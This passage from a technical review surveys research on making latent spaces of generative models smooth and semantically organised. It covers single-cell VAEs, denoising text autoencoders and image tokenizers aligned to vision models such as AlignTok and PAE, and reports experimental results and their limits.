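| Celebrity faces, tokenizer's code | 439 | 397 | 10.79 | 11.46 |

After training, tiny steps in latent space changed the images 10% to 30% less, as measured by LPIPS. This is better evidence about nearby points than a series of interpolated images, and Hahm and colleagues did not train on LPIPS. The improvement was smallest for the only model that works on a tokenizer's code, as most current generators do. FID got worse in all five rows of the table, usually slightly.

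Hahm and colleagues point out that a good FID can conflict with smoothness. A generator that reproduced only its training images, each from its own region of noise space, would have the best possible FID, but its output would change abruptly at every border between regions.

The stretches also remained very unequal. On celebrity faces, a measure of their inequality fell from 497 to 180, where 1 would mean that all stretches were the same.

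### Whether even change is similar meaning

The two experiments show that training can make outputs change more evenly, but an even change in pixels doesn't guarantee similar meaning. Suppose nine steps of an interpolation each change the pixels by 10 units, and one step changes them by 100 because a dog becomes a cat. The standard deviation of these changes is 27. If every step instead changes the pixels by 50 units and brings in a new animal, the standard deviation is 0, which is the best possible score.

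A cross-fade would also get a perfect score, and lowering the contrast of every image would improve the score too.

Pixel distance can also be larger for a trivial shift of a dog across a lawn than for a change to its eyes, so equalising pixel changes could make the space less semantic.

Distance between bottleneck features is a better measure of semantic similarity, but two shifts of the same length can still change the meaning by different amounts, as the smile shift and the random shift did.

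### A flat latent space for cells

Biologists use VAEs to study how cells develop. Each input lists how many RNA molecules from each gene were found in a single cell. Many methods assume that a cell develops along a straight line in the latent space. *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* (Palma, Rybakov and colleagues, 2025) trains a VAE called FlatVI to make this assumption more accurate.

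Their extra loss pushes the pullback metric $G(z)$ towards a constant multiple of the identity matrix, so that the decoder stretches every direction equally at every encoded cell. The geodesic between two cells is then close to a straight line. For counts, they measure output change by how easily one could tell two predicted distributions apart:

$$G(z)=\sum_g\frac{\theta_g}{\mu_g(\mu_g+\theta_g)}\,\nabla\mu_g\,\nabla\mu_g^\top$$

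Here $\mu_g$ is the predicted mean count of gene $g$, and $\theta_g$ describes how much its counts vary. A change from 1 molecule to 2 therefore matters more than a change from 100 to 101, as it should. Pixel distance lacks this property.

Palma and colleagues first simulated 1,000 cells of three types with ten genes, and trained VAEs with two latent dimensions. For each cell, they found the three nearest neighbours by straight-line distance and by geodesic distance, and counted how many appeared in both lists.

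| Strength of the flattening loss | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 66% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 7 | 72% |
| 10 | 80% |

The strongest setting did best, with no loss of accuracy in the predicted means, but the improvement across settings was too erratic to support a smooth trend. With the ordinary VAE, the two distance measures already agreed on two thirds of the neighbours. The test also checks only whether these measures agree, not whether neighbouring cells are biologically alike.

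For real cells, they left out an intermediate time point, trained a model to carry cells from earlier to later times through the latent space, and compared its predictions with the omitted cells. The average distance between predicted and real cells in the latent space fell by 26% for differentiating human embryonic cells and by 21% for mouse cells being reprogrammed. These figures are hard to interpret, since flattening can change the scale of the latent space. The distance between decoded gene counts fell by 3% and 6%, respectively.

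A third dataset covers developing pancreas cells, which have six known final types. An analysis of movement through the latent space identified all six with FlatVI and five with the ordinary VAE. This is the study's most direct evidence linking the latent space to biological meaning, though it comes from one dataset.

Palma and colleagues warn that a flat latent space is a poor fit for some processes. Dividing cells, for example, go through a cycle, so a straight line between opposite stages passes through states that no cell is ever in.

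### Sentences with missing words

Shen and colleagues proved that an ordinary text autoencoder's loss doesn't require similar sentences to be neighbours in latent space. Their remedy was to train the model to recover each sentence after random words were removed. They tested it on about 630,000 restaurant-review sentences of fewer than 16 words, comparing it with a model of the same architecture that learned to reproduce each sentence from the intact original.

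Deleting words during training tends to place similar sentences close together in the latent space, because sentences such as "the food was good" and "the food was bad" can be reduced to the same fragment.

In the neighbour test, Shen and colleagues found the ten sentences most similar to each test sentence by edit distance, which counts the words one must insert, delete or replace. They then measured how many of the ten had codes among the nearest to the test sentence's code. The denoising model did best of five kinds of autoencoder, ahead of two that add noise to the code instead of the sentence, including a VAE with a KL weight of 0.15. For noise, deleting words worked better than masking or replacing them, possibly because replacement never links sentences of different lengths.

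Edit distance measures wording, though, so "the food was good" counts as close to its opposite. The few printed examples suggest that neighbours became closer in meaning too. For a sentence praising a waitress as attentive and personable, the plain model's neighbours included a complaint about a cashier who didn't smile, while the denoising model's neighbours all praised the staff.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether directions in the latent space have a consistent meaning. They averaged the codes of 100 past-tense sentences and of 100 present-tense sentences, then shifted the codes of other sentences by the difference between the two averages. The tense changed for 50% of sentences in the denoising model, 49% in the VAE and 10% in the plain model. Human judges comparing the denoising model and the VAE rated the denoising model successful on 45% of the usable sentences, about 14 points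 more than the VAE.

The plain model's shifted codes decoded to mostly unchanged sentences, with a BLEU score of 82, where 100 means identical wording. A small step from a code therefore changed the sentence little, even though the nearest other codes could belong to unrelated sentences. The plain model's tense step may also have been shorter, because averages of poorly sorted sentences lie close together.

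A larger move in latent space, one and a half times the difference between positive and negative reviews, changed the sentiment of 74% of sentences in the denoising model and 25% in the plain one. But the denoising model's outputs lost most of the original wording, with a BLEU score of only 18.

### Pulling image codes towards a vision model

An image tokenizer can't learn the difference between a dog and a lorry from reconstruction alone, so many researchers now take it from a vision model that someone else has trained. Yao, Yang and Wang did this in *Reconstruction vs. Generation* (2025), whose tokenizer is VA-VAE. From the descriptions by Chen and colleagues and by Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Affine Tok*, the method works like this:

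1. The tokenizer's encoder turns an image into a grid of codes, while a frozen vision model turns the same image into a grid of features.
2. A projection converts each code to the format of the features.
3. One extra loss pulls each projected code towards the feature at the same position.
4. Another extra loss compares pairs of positions within the image, so that two patches that are alike for the vision model also get similar codes.
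5. The usual reconstruction losses stay in place. After training, engineers discard the vision model and train a diffusion model on the codes.

To build AlignTok, Chen and colleagues first freeze the vision model DINOv2 and train an adapter that compresses its 1,024 numbers per position to 32, along with a decoder that turns these into pictures. The codes keep their semantic content, but the pictures have shifted colours and poor detail. Next, the team unfreezes everything and trains for reconstruction, penalising any change in the codes from the first stage. Finally, they train the decoder alone.

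The weight of the penalty in the middle stage gives a clean experiment, because every version starts from the same point.

| Penalty weight | Linear probing accuracy | Pixel accuracy (PSNR, higher is better) | LPIPS of reconstructions | FID of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 26.29 | 0.110 | 3.05 |
| 1 | 35.1% | 25.62 | 0.121 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 40.6% | 23.70 | 0.163 | 2.48 |
| 10 | 40.9% | 22.63 | 0.189 | 2.59 |

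The top row gives the clearest causal evidence that training for reconstruction makes codes less semantic. The encoder started with codes arranged by a strong vision model, and reconstruction training without a penalty destroyed most of that arrangement. The bottom row reconstructs less accurately, with 2.3 times the squared pixel error of the top row. Its generated images are worse than at weight 1, though still better than with no penalty.

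With AlignTok, Chen and colleagues got better images in 50 sampling steps than VA-VAE gave in 250. They attribute this to a smoother latent space, where the errors from taking fewer steps cause only minor variations. This is indirect evidence of local continuity, because smaller errors by the diffusion model could also explain the result.

### Using the vision model as the encoder

Zheng, Ma and colleagues went further in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025). As Chen and colleagues describe it, they use a pretrained vision model as the encoder without changing it. The procedure is simple:

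1. Pass each image through the frozen vision model and keep the full features.
2. Train only a decoder to turn the features back into the image.
3. Train a diffusion model to generate features, and decode them into pictures.

Such a space has the same neighbourhoods as the vision model by construction, so the difficulty is in generating from it. Ordinary diffusion training becomes unstable with so many numbers per position, and Zheng and colleagues had to adapt the noise schedule to the dimension and widen the last part of the network.

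Their encoder also never learned to keep fine detail. On ImageNet, the reconstructions have an FID of 0.57, compared with 0.26 for AlignTok.

### Training continuity and meaning separately

*What Matters for Diffusion-Friendly Latent Manifold?* (May 2026) comes closest to separating the different senses of "nearby points give similar outputs". Its tokenizer, the Prior-Aligned Autoencoder (PAE), contains a frozen vision model. A small trained network adds pixel detail to the vision model's features and compresses them to 32 numbers per position. Three extra losses shape the codes, and the researchers could switch each one on or off:

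- The structure loss makes the similarities between positions within one image match those in the vision model's features.
- The continuity loss moves a code a medium and a large distance in the same random direction and decodes both points. It penalises the difference between the medium image and the original reconstruction, and between the large and the medium image, in pixels and in LPIPS.
- The meaning loss makes each code, and the average code of the whole image, point in the same direction as a compressed version of the vision model's features.

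The study measures local perceptual continuity as the average LPIPS change when a code moves in a random direction, so lower means smoother. It measures semantic neighbour quality as the share of images whose nearest neighbour has the same class label. The neighbour search uses codes averaged over all positions and covers 100 ImageNet classes at a time, so chance is about 1%.

| Extra losses | Perceptual change | Nearest neighbour has same class | FID of reconstructions | FID of generated images |
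|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.320 | 19% | 0.24 | 7.18 |
| Structure only | 0.296 | 26% | 0.25 | 2.74 |
| Continuity only | 0.221 | 24% | 0.26 | 2.53 |
| Meaning only | 0.286 | 39% | 0.25 | 2.63 |
| Continuity and meaning | 0.176 | 45% | 0.27 | 2.08 |
| All three | 0.170 | 50% | 0.26 | 1.86 |

The continuity loss reduced perceptual change by 31% but raised the share of same-class neighbours by only 5 points. The meaning loss reduced perceptual change by 11% and raised the share by 20 points. Local continuity and semantic neighbourhoods are therefore largely separate properties, and training can increase either or both.

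Each loss improved its own measure most, as expected, because the continuity loss contains LPIPS and the meaning loss uses averaged codes. The effects on generated images matter more, because no loss targeted them. Each of the three losses, used alone, improved the images by about the same amount, so we can't tell from these results which property matters most.

Generic regularisation helped less than the three losses together. In a comparison with longer tokenizer training, a KL penalty with a weight of $10^{-6}$ improved the FID of generated images from 7.79 to 5.17, while the three losses brought it to 1.80.

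This "local" measure uses large steps. It averages over steps of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 times the length of the code, with most weight on the smallest. A PAE code has 8,192 numbers and a length of about 90, so even the smallest step moves it 9 units. The continuity loss also rotates codes by up to 85 degrees, close to the roughly 90 degrees between two random directions. The study's results therefore apply to a broad region around each code, and smaller steps could behave differently.

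The lower perceptual change isn't due to a decoder that ignores its input, because the reconstructions stayed almost as good as before.

### Whether the midpoint has the middle meaning

In August 2026, Yu and colleagues tested a stricter property than interpolated FID, which doesn't check what the image decoded from a midpoint shows. They decoded the midpoint between a code and its nearest neighbour, passed the resulting image through a vision model, and checked whether its features lay halfway between those of the two original images.

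The score adds two errors. If the originals are 10 units apart in feature space and the decoded midpoint is 7 units along the line between them, the first error is 2, because halfway is 5 units. If the decoded midpoint is also 3 units off the line, the second error is 3, and the score is 5.

Across 14 public tokenizers, this score correlated at 0.96 with the FID of generated images, compared with 0.90 for interpolated FID. Because a correlation can't show that consistent midpoints cause better images, Yu and colleagues also trained a tokenizer with two new components. One uses a vision model's summary of the whole image to coordinate meaning across its patches. The other estimates the average clean code that a diffusion model would predict from a noisy one, and trains that average to have the right meaning.

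With both components, the FID of generated images after short training fell from 4.44 to 3.28. The midpoint score improved by only about 1%, from 52.1 to 51.5, so most of the benefit probably came from something the score doesn't measure well. Better separation of the classes is a plausible explanation, since linear probing accuracy rose from 62% to 73%.

To check global order, they computed the direction from one class's average code to another's twice, using different images each time, and counted how often the two directions differed by more than a set angle. The component that coordinates meaning reduced the count by 69% on average. The direction between two classes therefore became more consistent across images, but this doesn't establish that similar classes lie closer together.

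### The cost in detail

When a latent code has few numbers, organizing it by meaning reduces the detail it can store. Texture, small lettering and exact colours matter for reconstructing a photograph, but they provide little information about what it shows. For example, a loss that gives two photographs of terriers similar codes leaves less room for the differences between their coats.

How much reconstruction suffers depends on how strongly training enforces smooth or semantic structure. In PAE, all three losses together raised reconstruction FID only from 0.24 to 0.26 (lower is better), while in AlignTok a heavy penalty more than doubled the pixel error. Longer codes reduce the conflict between structure and reconstruction. With 64 numbers per position, VA-VAE had a slightly better reconstruction FID than a plain VAE (0.14 against 0.17) and nearly four times its linear probing accuracy.

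Tokenizers built for fidelity still reconstruct images better. On 200,000 photographs from the web, FLUX's tokenizer had a reconstruction FID of 0.10, compared with 0.44 for AlignTok. But a text-to-image model trained with AlignTok had a better FID (30.3) than one trained with FLUX's tokenizer for the same number of steps (35.8). Reconstruction may matter more for editing a photograph, where the untouched parts should stay exactly as they were.

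### The vision model's idea of similarity

Alignment copies its measure of which images are similar from another model rather than discovering it, so the results depend on the model copied. PAE's generated images had an FID (lower is better) of 1.80 with DINOv2 as the source, 2.32 with SigLIP 2, which learns to match images with text, and 3.65 with MAE, which learns to fill in hidden parts of pictures. But MAE gave the best reconstructions of the three. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with AlignTok, so copying a model trained to predict pixels seems to make similarity in the latent space depend more on pixels.

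Copying a vision model's features also makes some tests circular, because a score based on similar features, such as the midpoint score, will favour a tokenizer trained to match them. Class labels are a better check because people assigned them. PAE's meaning loss raised the share of same-class neighbours from 19% to 39%, which shows that the copied order agrees with human categories to a useful degree.

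However, a tokenizer that groups images by category could still separate two pictures that people find similar in lighting or pose. The image studies here score meaning with labels or vision-model features. Human judgements of similarity on named aspects, like those that Wang, Nitzan and colleagues collected, could show which kinds of similarity alignment strengthens and which it weakens.
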